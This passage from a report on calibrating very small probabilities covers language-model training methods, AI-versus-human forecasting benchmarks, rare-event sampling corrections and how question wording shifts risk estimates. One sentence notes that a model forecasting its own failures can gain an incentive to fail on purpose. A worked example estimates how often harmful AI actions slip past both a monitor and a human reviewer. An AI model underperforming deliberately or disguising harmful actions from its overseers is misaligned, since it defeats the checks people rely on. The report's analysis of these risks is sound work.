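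Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoid having to sample the numbers. When a language model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. ConfTuner looks at the tokens for 0 to 100 and calculates the Brier score that the model would get on average:

Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where qᵢ is the model's probability of writing the number i. They call this the tokenised Brier score. Because the formula covers all 101 numbers, one outcome tells the training algorithm how to adjust the model's preference for each of them. Li and colleagues prove that the model minimizes the expected score by putting all its weight on the number closest to the true chance.

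The method needed only 2,000 training questions and four minutes on four graphics processors. On HotpotQA, it reduced the calibration error from 0.48 to 0.04 for a Llama model, but only from 0.63 to 0.42 for a Qwen model. However, among the probabilities the model can state, 0 is the closest to both one in a thousand and one in a million. Adding tokens for smaller probabilities would help little as long as the loss is a Brier score.

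| Method | Smallest report | Next smallest | Best report for 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues | 0, clipped to ε | 10% | 0 for both |
| Li and colleagues | 0% | 1% | 0% for both |
| Tan and colleagues | 0, scored as 0.5% | 1, scored as 1.5% | 0 for both |
| Damani and colleagues | Any number from 0 to 1 | No fixed step | Different numbers, with rewards about a millionth apart |

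Only RLCR lets a model state a probability of one in a million, and its Brier penalty gives the model little incentive to do so. None of the four papers reports how accurate its models are below one in a thousand. Expected calibration error, the usual measure of success, couldn't show this. A model that answered "one in a million" to a thousand questions, each with a true chance of one in a thousand, would have an expected calibration error of about 0.001, while the best results above are around 0.02.

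### How many rare cases the models practised on

None of these papers counts the training questions that the model had less than a 1% chance of answering correctly. RLCR's training set may have included quite a few, since a third of its questions came without either of the paragraphs needed to answer them.

Training would have provided little evidence of how small the chance of a right answer was on the hardest questions. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 attempts at each question. If the chance of a right answer is 1%, all 32 attempts fail 72% of the time, and if it is one in a thousand, they all fail 97% of the time. Even if each of the 640,000 attempts in the whole run had a one-in-a-million chance of being right, there would be about an even chance of seeing no right answers at all. ConfTuner's 2,000 outcomes could provide even less evidence about probabilities this small.

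Damani and colleagues left out a common step in the training algorithm that divides the rewards by their spread within each group of attempts, hoping that this would help the model learn from badly miscalibrated examples. Including that step could seriously distort reported probabilities near zero. When all 32 attempts at a question are wrong, their rewards differ only because of the stated probabilities, and the attempt with the lowest one gets a very slightly higher reward. Dividing by the spread makes this tiny difference produce a full-sized update. For a question that the model gets right once in a thousand attempts, 97% of the groups would push its reported probability towards zero, however small it already was.

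### Forecasting real events

A model can't make an election result or a company's sales match its forecast. When events are outside the model's control, a developer can score its forecasts with the log score, or a rule that puts even more weight on small probabilities, without giving the model an incentive to fail on purpose. That incentive can arise when the model forecasts its own future failures. But each real event provides only one outcome, often months later.

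AI systems have become very good at this kind of forecasting. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a regular contest between its professional forecasters and AI bots. In summer 2026, its team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The gap had been 1.25 points in the spring and 20 points a year before that. Individual professionals still held the top four places and six of the top ten.

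ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and others from regularly updated data, such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the best system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters (one-sided p = 0.41), as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi AI's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty, which becomes less reliable with time.

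Neither result is much evidence about accuracy at probabilities near one in a million. Metaculus only accepts forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions. Its points are based on the log score, at 100 points per nat. On a question with a true chance of 0.1%, a forecaster who says 1% loses about 0.7 points on average, so the contest does reward some accuracy in that range. But a p-value of 0.935 for a gap of 0.26 points implies a standard error of about three points. Even if every question had been about such an event, a difference of 0.7 points would have been too small to distinguish from noise.

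ForecastBench uses the Brier score, adjusted for difficulty. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard converts this score to a scale on which 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The Brier score can grade any probability, including zero. An earlier Forecasting Research Institute post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put a year of progress at 0.015 Brier points, the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Grok model released a year later. A system that confuses one in a thousand with one in a million loses a millionth of a point, which is 1/15,000 of that year's progress.

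Matching human forecasters is also evidence of accuracy only where those forecasters are accurate. Nobody has shown that superforecasters can tell a one-in-a-thousand event from a one-in-a-million one, so a system that matches them overall might share their errors on very small probabilities.

### More capable models, worse tails

A yes-or-no question tests a forecast at only one threshold. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, May 2026) showed that a model can look accurate at that threshold while its forecasts of extreme values get worse.

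ForecastBench-Sim is a benchmark built from Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which players build empires. AI players play out a game, which the benchmark freezes partway through to describe the world in a written report. A language model then forecasts quantities such as a civilisation's treasury, territory or population at seven later points. Because the games are newly generated, the model can't have seen the results in training.

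The benchmark has two types of question about each quantity. The first is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the Romans will have more money on turn 180 than on turn 60, and is scored with the Brier score. The second requires five percentiles of the future value, from the 10th to the 90th, and is scored with the CRPS, which adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold.

Merrill and colleagues then compared the accuracy of 28 models with their general capability, measured by an index of standard benchmarks. On the yes-or-no questions, more capable models tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of +0.45. On the percentile questions, they tended to be more accurate at the nearest point in time (+0.67) but less accurate at the furthest (−0.42).

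The difference in question format doesn't explain this. For the four quantities that often decline during a game, Merrill and colleagues also turned the percentile forecasts into probabilities for yes-or-no questions and scored those. The same forecasts gave a correlation of +0.50 under the Brier score and −0.50 under the CRPS.

The problem was at the 90th percentile. When something was growing fast, the more capable models detected the pattern and extended it, which raised their 90th percentiles enormously but hardly changed their 10th percentiles. Suppose a quantity starts at 1,000, grows for a while, and then falls back to 1,000. The penalty for a 90th percentile that is too high is a tenth of the error, so the penalty is 900 for a forecast of 10,000 and 99,900 for a forecast of a million. Both forecasters could still have given a 60% chance that the quantity would rise, in which case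 they would get the same Brier score on that question.

To find out what caused the reversal, Merrill and colleagues gave the models series of plain numbers from simulated epidemics, in which infections grow exponentially until an intervention brings them down. They repeated the test with straight-line growth followed by the same kind of drop, and then with real data:

| Data | Correlation of capability with CRPS accuracy | 95% interval |
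|---|---|---|
| Simulated games, furthest point | −0.42 | −0.72 to −0.02 |
| 50 simulated epidemics | −0.62 | −0.83 to −0.26 |
| Straight-line growth with drops | +0.61 | +0.30 to +0.82 |
| Covid-19 cases, 60 countries | −0.54 | −0.78 to −0.19 |
| House prices, 19 US cities, 36 months ahead | −0.67 | −0.82 to −0.40 |
| 12 episodes of hyperinflation | −0.59 | −0.82 to −0.25 |
| US measles, 1,339 state seasons, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 | −0.69 to −0.03 |

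So the more capable models did worse only when a sudden drop followed accelerating growth. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no reversal.

Merrill and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 in two sizes, each with and without the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. They did this because comparing different companies' models can't show which part of "capability" makes forecasts worse. On the simulated epidemics, greater size and assistant training each worsened the long-range forecasts, and together they worsened them by more than the sum of their separate effects.

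Some of these results are weaker evidence than they appear. Merrill and colleagues picked the Covid-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had already broken down in them, and every simulated epidemic ended in a decline. This is close to the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who sees only accelerating numbers may be right to give continued growth a substantial chance, but will score badly for it on a test made up entirely of reversals. The measles and game data are better evidence, because the measles data include every usable season from 1928 to 1962, mild or severe, and the games weren't selected for reversals. But these two datasets have the smallest correlations in the table, with intervals that only just exclude zero.

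The models also had to forecast most of the series without knowing what the numbers represented. Telling them that the measles figures described a communicable disease weakened the correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08 in the models that completed both versions. For Covid-19, naming the country and start date reversed the correlation, from −0.49 to +0.39. But naming the hyperinflation episodes made no difference, even though the models correctly identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model tested, mentioned that a currency reform could stabilise prices but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

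These errors were overestimates of extreme growth, so they would produce false alarms about a rising risk more often than false reassurance. They also involve much less extreme probabilities than a safety argument does. The highest percentile that Merrill and colleagues asked for was the 90th, which the outcome should exceed one time in ten if the forecaster is well calibrated. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add percentile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026. Even if these went as far as the 99.9th percentile, the outcome would exceed a perfectly calibrated forecast only about once in a thousand questions.

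## Practice data for very small probabilities

If a training set has 10,000 questions about one-in-a-million events, there is a 99% chance that none of the events happens. Training on those outcomes would push a model's answers towards zero whether the true chances were one in a million or one in a billion. To teach the difference, a developer needs training data in which more of the events happen, or something to train on besides outcomes.

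### Enriched samples

Suppose a company has logs of 100 million requests, 100 of which led to some failure. The company could train on an enriched sample, which keeps every failure but only a random fraction r of the successes. With r = 1/10,000, the sample has 100 failures and about 10,000 successes, so failures make up about 1% of it.

A model trained on this sample learns odds that are too high by a known factor. (The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen.) For requests that fail with probability p, the odds of failure in the sample are p/(r(1 − p)), so multiplying the fitted odds by r gives the true odds. If the fitted odds are 1/100, the corrected odds are

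1/100 × 1/10,000 = 1/1,000,000,

which is a probability of about one in a million. For a model that works with logits, this means subtracting ln(10,000), or about 9.2.

Advertisers use the same correction to predict clicks. According to *PBODL* (2017), engineers at Tencent typically discarded enough non-clicks to leave about ten for each click. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (2001), King and Zeng recommended the correction to political scientists who study wars. Only 1,042 of the 303,814 pairs of countries in their data were at war, and they concluded that researchers could drop nearly 300,000 of the peaceful pairs and lose little.

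Discarding most of the non-events loses little because almost all the information is in the events. For a simple failure rate, the variance of the estimated log odds is about 1/k + 1/m, where k is the number of failures and m the number of successes. With the company's 100 failures, keeping only 10,000 successes raises the variance by just 1%, while keeping only 100 doubles it. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2021) proves a similar result for a broad class of models. In one of the paper's simulations, the variance fell by a factor of about nine as the number of events grew eightfold, from 32 to 256, even though the number of records grew a thousandfold.

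These studies used models that output a number directly, so using this method to train a language model's stated probabilities is still a proposal. The language model could state a probability for the original requests, and a program could convert it to the odds in the enriched sample before scoring it. Under the log score, saying one in a thousand when the truth is one in a million would have an expected penalty of 2.3 nats per example, compared with 0.00099 without enrichment. But the enriched sample has only about one ten-thousandth as many examples, so the total penalty over a million original requests would fall from about 990 nats to about 230. Enrichment therefore increases the penalty per example without adding any evidence.

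### Too few events

King and Zeng also showed that logistic regression, which calculates log odds from a weighted sum of features, tends to underestimate the probability of rare events. Suppose failures are more common for longer requests. A handful of recorded failures will probably not include the shortest request that can fail, so the model sets the boundary too high and gives borderline requests too low a probability. In a simple case, King and Zeng approximate the error in the log odds as

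(π̄ − 0.5) / (nπ̄(1 − π̄)),

where n is the number of records and π̄ the average probability. For a rare event this is about −1/(2k), so five failures would make the estimated odds about 10% too low, and 100 failures about 0.5% too low.

Treating the fitted log odds as exact causes a second underestimate. If their variance is V, King and Zeng's correction multiplies a small probability by about 1 + V/2. The best report is the average of the possible probabilities, as it was for the forecaster torn between one in 100,000 and one in ten million.

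King and Zeng warn that no sample is large enough to avoid these problems if the event is rare enough. In a simulation with 20,000 records and an event rate of 0.15%, which gives only about 30 events, their method and ordinary regression differed by 53.5 percentage points (0.535) on the relative risk, the ratio of the event's probabilities in two situations. The true ratio was about 7.4, so the difference was only about 7% of it. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, argues that the number of events matters more than their rarity. He considers 20 events in 1,000 records a problem but 2,000 in 100,000 adequate.

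If an estimate only needs to be within a factor of ten, this bias is minor once there are a few dozen events. With only a few events, the standard method may not find an estimate. *Optimal Subsampling for Large Sample Logistic Regression* (2017) simulated a million records with two events, and the method failed to find an estimate in 110 of 1,000 random resamples.

### When the odds correction fails

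The correction works only if the sampling depends on nothing except whether the event happened. King and Zeng give the example of comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random selection of Americans who don't have the disease. The patients also differ in how readily they seek medical care, and a model trained on this sample would wrongly use that difference to predict cancer. An AI developer would have the same problem if it took failures from testers who write attacks and successes from ordinary users. The model could learn to predict failure from the testers' style, and multiplying the odds by r wouldn't correct for that.

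Artificial events cause a similar problem. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that the correction works after discarding non-events but not after SMOTE, which creates extra events by blending real ones. SMOTE changes what the events look like as well as how common they are. Failures invented by a language model could have the same effect.

The model also has to be able to fit the true pattern. *Local case-control sampling* (2013) points out that if it can't, the corrected model generally differs from the best fit to the full data, however much data there is. King and Zeng therefore prefer to give each retained success extra weight (10,000 in the company's case) when the model's form is in doubt, although this makes estimates somewhat noisier. For models built from decision trees, Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced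 classification*, advise against using the formula and recommend learning the correction from data.

Even when the conditions hold, an estimate that is off by some factor before the correction is off by the same factor afterward. If a model gives 0.1% when the right probability for the enriched sample is 1%, its corrected estimate will be one in ten million instead of one in a million.

Large-scale tests may not check the corrected probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested their method on more than 300 billion ad impressions, with about one click for every 80 non-clicks, and measured how often the model ranked a clicked ad above an unclicked one. Multiplying all the odds by r doesn't change that ranking, so the result can't show whether the final probabilities were right. *Conversion-Based Dynamic-Creative-Optimization in Native Advertising* (2022) describes its correction for keeping one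 impression in a hundred as a rough approximation that is accurate only on average.

These studies also test models on the same kind of event they were trained on, so they provide no evidence that the skill carries over to other kinds. A company with records of many kinds of rare failure could test this by training a language model on enriched samples of some kinds and asking it to estimate the rates of the others. The company could then compare those estimates with the rates in its full logs.

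### Questions with computable answers

A model can practise on lottery and dice questions because the answers can be calculated. The chance of matching six numbers out of 49 is one in 13,983,816, and the chance of rolling eight sixes in a row is one in 1,679,616. Queues provide less familiar questions. If customers arrive at random at a single counter, service times follow an exponential distribution, and the clerk is busy half the time, the chance of finding at least 20 customers there is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. If the clerk is busy 60% of the time, the chance is about one in 27,000.

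The proposal is to train the model on how far its stated probability p is from the computed probability q on a logarithmic scale:

(log₁₀ p − log₁₀ q)².

Confusing one in a thousand with one in a million gives a penalty of 9 in either direction, and no luck is involved.

Training with this loss could teach a model to understate risks whenever it is uncertain. The forecaster who was torn between one in 100,000 and one in ten million would minimize the loss by reporting one in a million, although the honest answer is five in a million. The loss that Parulekar and Liu developed avoids this at α = 2 with no rarity premium, because it is minimized by reporting the average of the possible probabilities.

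There is good evidence that training on computed probabilities helps models with less extreme probabilities. In *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026) had a language model write nearly 15,000 scenarios about sport, healthcare and other subjects, and turn each into a small program. Running a program gave a distribution of answers to each question on a scale from 0 to 100. They trained two small open models on these distributions. A version trained only on sport also improved on healthcare.

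They then tested the models on multiple-choice benchmarks unrelated to the programs. The table gives the calibration error of Llama-3-8B. "Rescaled" means the original model with its logits divided by a single number fitted to each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Original | Trained on distributions | Trained on averages only | Original, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.112 | 0.216 | 0.100 |
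| TruthfulQA | 0.462 | 0.275 | 0.377 | 0.245 |
| HellaSwag | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.060 | 0.023 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.158 | 0.058 | 0.118 | 0.062 |
| Winogrande | 0.289 | 0.094 | 0.221 | 0.126 |

Rescaling did better than the training on three of the five benchmarks, but it needs known answers from each benchmark. Combining the two beat either one alone on four of the five. So some of the skill carries over, at least to questions with fairly large probabilities. The training answers came in steps of one point out of 100, and the programs found them largely by random sampling, which would seldom produce a one-in-a-million result.

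In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 models to generate random numbers from 24 kinds of distribution. On 12 other kinds, the error typically fell by a factor of two to four, and the models also gave more varied answers to requests such as naming a random city. But a model that produces an output once in a million tries won't necessarily state that probability when asked. Baldelli and colleagues also moved the probability of the most extreme values onto the edges of a limited range, so the models had no practice with the far tail.

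### From arithmetic to judgement

Success on lottery questions might show only that a model is good at arithmetic. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) separate arithmetic from judgment by hiding the rules of their simulations from the model. They simulate events such as a company defaulting on its debts, and give the model a memo about the company and some past cases with their outcomes. The model has to judge the probability from this information, while the researchers can compute it exactly.

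Giving a model more past cases didn't always help. On a simulated peer-review task, increasing the number of cases from zero to 50 raised GPT-5.6 Luna's error from 0.199 to 0.411 nats. The events in these simulations happen about 20% to 50% of the time. A version with one-in-a-million events would be a good test of judgement, but 50 past cases would almost never include such an event, so the model would have to rely on the description and its general knowledge.

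Real situations also differ from textbook questions in that the stated rules may be wrong. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of an accident at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-10,000 chance that it overlooks something important. If the accident has a 1% chance in that case, the possible oversight alone adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the calculated figure. Training a model only on questions about fair dice rewards it for ignoring such mistakes. Developers could add questions in which the dice might be loaded, but they would still have to choose how often the dice are loaded.

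Another option is to train on other models' estimates. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (2025), for example, uses several language models to label its synthetic data. This covers questions that have no formula, but if the labelling models all fail to distinguish one in a thousand from one in a million, the trained model will probably fail to as well.

A few practical fields already work with computed risks. *Spacecraft Collision Avoidance Challenge* (Uriot, Izzo and colleagues, 2020) describes a European Space Agency contest in which entrants predicted the final collision risk of objects passing close to each other in orbit. The computed risk gave entrants a target for every close approach, whether or not the objects collided.

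A direct test of transfer would compare two copies of a model. One would train on computed probabilities down to one in a billion, and the other on similar questions with no answer below 1%. Both would then estimate the frequencies of rare events that they could neither calculate nor remember, such as a manufacturer's unpublished failure rates. If the first copy came closer to the true frequencies on a logarithmic scale, practice with tiny probabilities would have improved its judgement. Extending that conclusion to one-off events would still be an assumption, because such events have no reference probability.

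### Breaking an event into steps

A rare event can also be the end of a chain of more common ones. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files, and the concern is that it will permanently destroy something important. In this invented example:

- one session in 100 includes a request to free up storage;
- in one such session in 100, the agent deletes a folder that someone needs;
- in one such deletion in 100, there is no backup.

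Multiplying the three probabilities gives one in a million. The second and third are conditional, meaning each assumes the earlier steps have happened.

Testers could score a model's forecast of each step separately. With 10,000 cases per step, each step would occur about 100 times, enough to measure each rate to within about 10% and the product to within about 17%. Getting the same precision by waiting for complete disasters would take about 33 million sessions. This saving depends on whether testers can set up the later steps, because collecting 10,000 mistaken deletions from ordinary logs would take 100 million sessions. Multilevel splitting, a method for estimating small probabilities, also multiplies conditional probabilities and restarts simulations from intermediate stages.

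Errors multiply along with the probabilities. If the model states half the correct probability at each of the three steps, its final answer is eight times too low. With six steps of one in ten, which also multiply to one in a million, it would be 64 times too low. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so if each step is typically off by a factor of two, the product is typically off by a factor of about 3.3 for three steps and 5.5 for six. The errors of a consistently overconfident model don't cancel this way because they all go in the same direction.

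Hidden dependence can ruin the product even when every forecast is right on its own. Suppose an automatic monitor misses one harmful action in a thousand, and so does a human reviewer. Multiplying the two suggests that both will miss one in a million. But if all the misses come from the 1% of harmful actions that are well disguised, and each check misses a tenth of those, both will miss

1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

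of all harmful actions, a hundred times as many. The second question should have been how often the reviewer misses an action *that the monitor has already missed*. The answer is one in ten, but learning it takes a collection of actions that got past the monitor.

A chain also covers only one route to the event. The agent might destroy a file by overwriting it, even if no one asked it to free up storage. The total probability is the sum over all separate routes, so leaving some out makes the estimate too low.

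*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes an experiment in which models broke forecasting questions into subquestions. The research for the subquestions took place two days after the research for the main questions, so any improvement could partly reflect newer information. The experiment also used the Brier score, which barely changes with errors in probabilities near zero.

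A simulation would make a cleaner test. Researchers could build simulated worlds in which a chain of events happens about once in 10,000 runs, and run each world a million times to get a reference probability. They could then ask a model for both a direct estimate and a step-by-step one. Some worlds would have a hidden cause that affects several steps. If the step-by-step estimates were more accurate than the direct ones only in worlds without a hidden cause, the step-by-step method would be least reliable for safeguards that can all fail for the same reason.

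## How the wording of a question changes small probabilities

The way someone asks about a rare event can enormously change the probability a forecaster reports. The clearest example comes from a survey attached to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. In the tournament, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated the risks of global disasters and tried to change each other's minds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median superforecaster put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and the median expert put it at 6%.

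The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates. They came largely from the UK and the US, according to a post that Williams wrote with the institute. When asked for percentages, they gave answers much like those of the tournament's participants. The institute then went back to people from the same sample with ten examples of events whose probabilities are known. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of each disaster:

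| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

None of the examples were about AI, nuclear war or pandemics. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Rodriguez and Harris (2024) interviewed Karger, the institute's research director, about the result. He thinks people who state a low probability often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. He mentions Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance that it causes human extinction at about 15%.

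The survey can't show which set of answers is closer to the truth. But someone who thought 5% and one in 15 million were equally likely to be right should report the average, about 2.5%, so taking the low answer seriously only halves the estimate.

### Was it the odds or the examples?

The second round changed the answer format and added examples, and people were also answering for a second time. Any of these could have affected the probabilities they gave.

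Some direct evidence suggests that the examples mattered. Karger says that when the institute repeated the exercise without the lowest examples, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have had no idea how small one in ten million is, or they may have used the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely", but either way their answers depended more on the list than on the size of the risk.

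The format probably contributed too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) reviews research showing that people generally perceive "5%" as less likely than "1 in 20". Someone with only a vague feeling that a risk is low might therefore accept "0.1%" but find "1 in 1,000" too high and write a larger X, as one reader argued in a comment on the institute's announcement. But the format alone is unlikely to account for a factor of several hundred thousand.

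Another commenter suggested an experiment to help separate the effect of the examples from that of the odds format. One group would see examples with tiny probabilities, written as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. The other would answer in odds but see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident (1 in 100). If the examples matter more than the format, the first group should give lower estimates.

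As of Karger's September 2024 interview, nobody had asked experts or superforecasters the second version of the question. An institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected a smaller effect in these groups, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. But a smaller effect could still be very large. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance of extinction caused by AI, which a thousandfold drop would reduce to about one in 260,000.

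Wording can affect experts' forecasts too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked some AI researchers for the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others for the probability that it would happen by a given year. The questions are logically equivalent, but the answers differed for every event in the survey. The survey's fixed probabilities went no lower than 10%, so the result is only weak evidence of how experts handle probabilities like one in a million.

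The institute has since started a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on how to ask for low probabilities. In the 2024 interview, Karger said some ways of asking were producing more accurate forecasts than others. He then had data from only a few hundred people and didn't know whether the finding would hold up.

### Scales and reference events

An ordinary probability scale has almost no room for small numbers. On a line ten centimetres long that runs from 0 to 1, one in a thousand is a tenth of a millimetre from the end, and one in a million is indistinguishable from zero. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical experts who had to mark their estimates on a line labelled only at 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with it, and seemed to space their marks so that they looked neat. Asking them to imagine 100 patients with particular characteristics didn't work well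 either, because the cancer in question was rare. (A group of 100 also can't represent any frequency between zero and 1%.)

A logarithmic scale gives each tenfold step the same amount of space. Ritchie (2005), in *The Improbability Scale*, proposed describing an event of probability p by the number −log₁₀ p, so that one in a thousand is 3 and one in a million is 6. He listed familiar events to give people a feeling for the numbers:

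| Event | Approximate probability | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow is your birthday | 1 in 365 | 2.6 |
| Lightning strikes you within a given year | 1 in 280,000 | 5.4 |
| You are dealt a royal flush in five cards | 1 in 650,000 | 5.8 |
| You win the Powerball jackpot with one ticket | 1 in 120 million | 8.1 |

The scale value for independent events all happening is the sum of their individual values. For example, being struck by lightning on your birthday has a value of 8.0, which makes it about as unlikely as winning the lottery.

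A logarithmic scale could make people's estimates too low if those who can't decide between two numbers pick the midpoint on the scale, which is lower than the numbers' average.

The "1 in N" format avoids long strings of zeros, but readers often misunderstand it. Schneider and colleagues report that some people think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. Anyone who made that mistake in the extinction survey would have entered a large N to express a large risk. People also tend to see "1 in 20" as less risky than "10 in 200". Schneider and colleagues recommend using the same denominator throughout, which here would mean comparing 1,000 in a million with 1 in a million.

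Words are worse than any of these formats for reporting small probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defines "unlikely" as any probability from 0 to 33%. Precise numbers can be worth the effort even when they look overconfident. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum quotes the psychologist Barbara Mellers, whose research found that verbal phrases and scales with too few categories made geopolitical forecasts less accurate. Her co-author Jeffrey Friedman said that precision helped especially with very rare events, such as mass atrocities. Such events are rare by the standards of political forecasting, but their probabilities are well above one in a million.

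A forecaster can estimate a small probability by comparing the event with others of known frequency. In the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that someone in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Her first guess was below one in a million. After he told her that the figure for lightning was about one in 300,000, she changed her answer to one in 70,000. Karger put the correct value at around one in 50,000. The comparison improved her estimate, but Karger cautioned that nobody yet knows whether this method works on average.

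Comparing an event with a list of known events gives a more precise estimate when the probabilities on the list are closer together. Someone who places an event between having a birthday tomorrow and being struck by lightning has narrowed its probability to a range whose ends differ by a factor of nearly 800. If they take the geometric mean of the two ends as their estimate, the known events must be no more than a factor of 100 apart for the estimate to be within a factor of ten.

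The list must also define each event precisely. Ritchie's 1 in 280,000 is the chance of being struck by lightning in one year, while the survey's 1 in 300,000 is the chance of being killed by it over a lifetime. The numbers are almost the same, but at Ritchie's rate the chance of being struck at some point in 80 years is about 1 in 3,500.

Researchers could guard against the problem in the extinction survey by giving different people different lists of examples, all extending well below any plausible answer. If the estimates changed with the list, as some did when the institute cut its lowest examples, the researchers would know not to trust those estimates.

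### Predicting other forecasters

None of these methods can grade an estimate of extinction risk, since nobody would be alive to collect a reward if extinction happened. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend grading people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. In their method, called reciprocal scoring, an organiser randomly assigns highly accurate forecasters to two teams. Each team predicts the other's median forecast, and both can learn their scores within days.

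Scoring a forecast against another forecast, rather than against an outcome that is nearly always zero, has a technical advantage for small probabilities. An organiser can measure the error as a ratio, and so can heavily penalise confusing one in a thousand with one in a million every time. Measuring the error in squared percentage points would lose this advantage.

The method appears to work for ordinary questions. Karger described a test in which 1,500 members of the public forecast events whose outcomes would soon be known. A third had no financial incentive, a third earned more for being accurate under a proper scoring rule, and a third earned more for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two groups with incentives were about equally accurate, and both did better than the group without one.

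Reciprocal scoring can't correct an error that the wording of a question causes in everyone. If both teams expect everyone to say 5%, then 5% gets a perfect score, and nobody can gain by changing their own answer. The same would be true if they expected everyone to say one in 15 million. Karger and colleagues want to design the rules so that careful, honest forecasting is the only stable strategy, which means making collusion and lazy guessing unattractive. Even that wouldn't help if careful, honest people shared the same misconception about small numbers. Karger and colleagues call agreement a "silver-standard" measure and advise trusting it only where it has been shown to reduce noise or bias, or to predict real outcomes. They also want forecasters to practise on probabilities below 1% in simulated worlds.

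It also matters whose forecasts the AI predicts. In the tournament, the median chance of extinction caused by AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among experts, so the "right" answer differs about eightfold between the two groups. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, so their track records don't settle which group to use.

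Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that tournament participants who were better at predicting others' views gave lower estimates of every catastrophic risk. People who were strongly concerned about AI also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts would be. These findings are weak evidence that the lower estimates are right, because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone who assumes this will predict the median well if their own view is close to it, and in percentage points, an estimate of 0.1% is much closer to a median of 1% than an estimate of 20% is.

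### Language models and probability words

Language models would be convenient subjects for the experiment that separates the effect of odds from the effect of examples, because a model can start a new conversation with no memory of its earlier answers. Three studies from 2026 examined related effects, but at much larger probabilities.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into whole numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, but gave most of them higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models' numbers for "unlikely" and "improbable" were also higher than people's, so when a model calls a side effect "unlikely",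 a reader may think it rarer than the model's own number would imply. There was weaker evidence that the gap is larger for negative words than for positive ones (p = 0.05).

The same study tested whether models use probability words consistently. It gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number that word meant. GPT-5.5 did best, with answers an average of 4.5 percentage points from the original number. Four models had an average error above 25 points, which is worse than answering 50 every time. Even GPT-5.5's error is 45 times as large as a probability of one in a thousand. The models also had to answer in whole numbers, so they couldn't give any answer between 0 and 1%.

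Asking a model to explain its answers usually made them more stable, but not always for the lowest probabilities. When GPT-5.4 nano had to explain the number it assigned to "impossible", it sometimes answered 50%, and at least once 90%.

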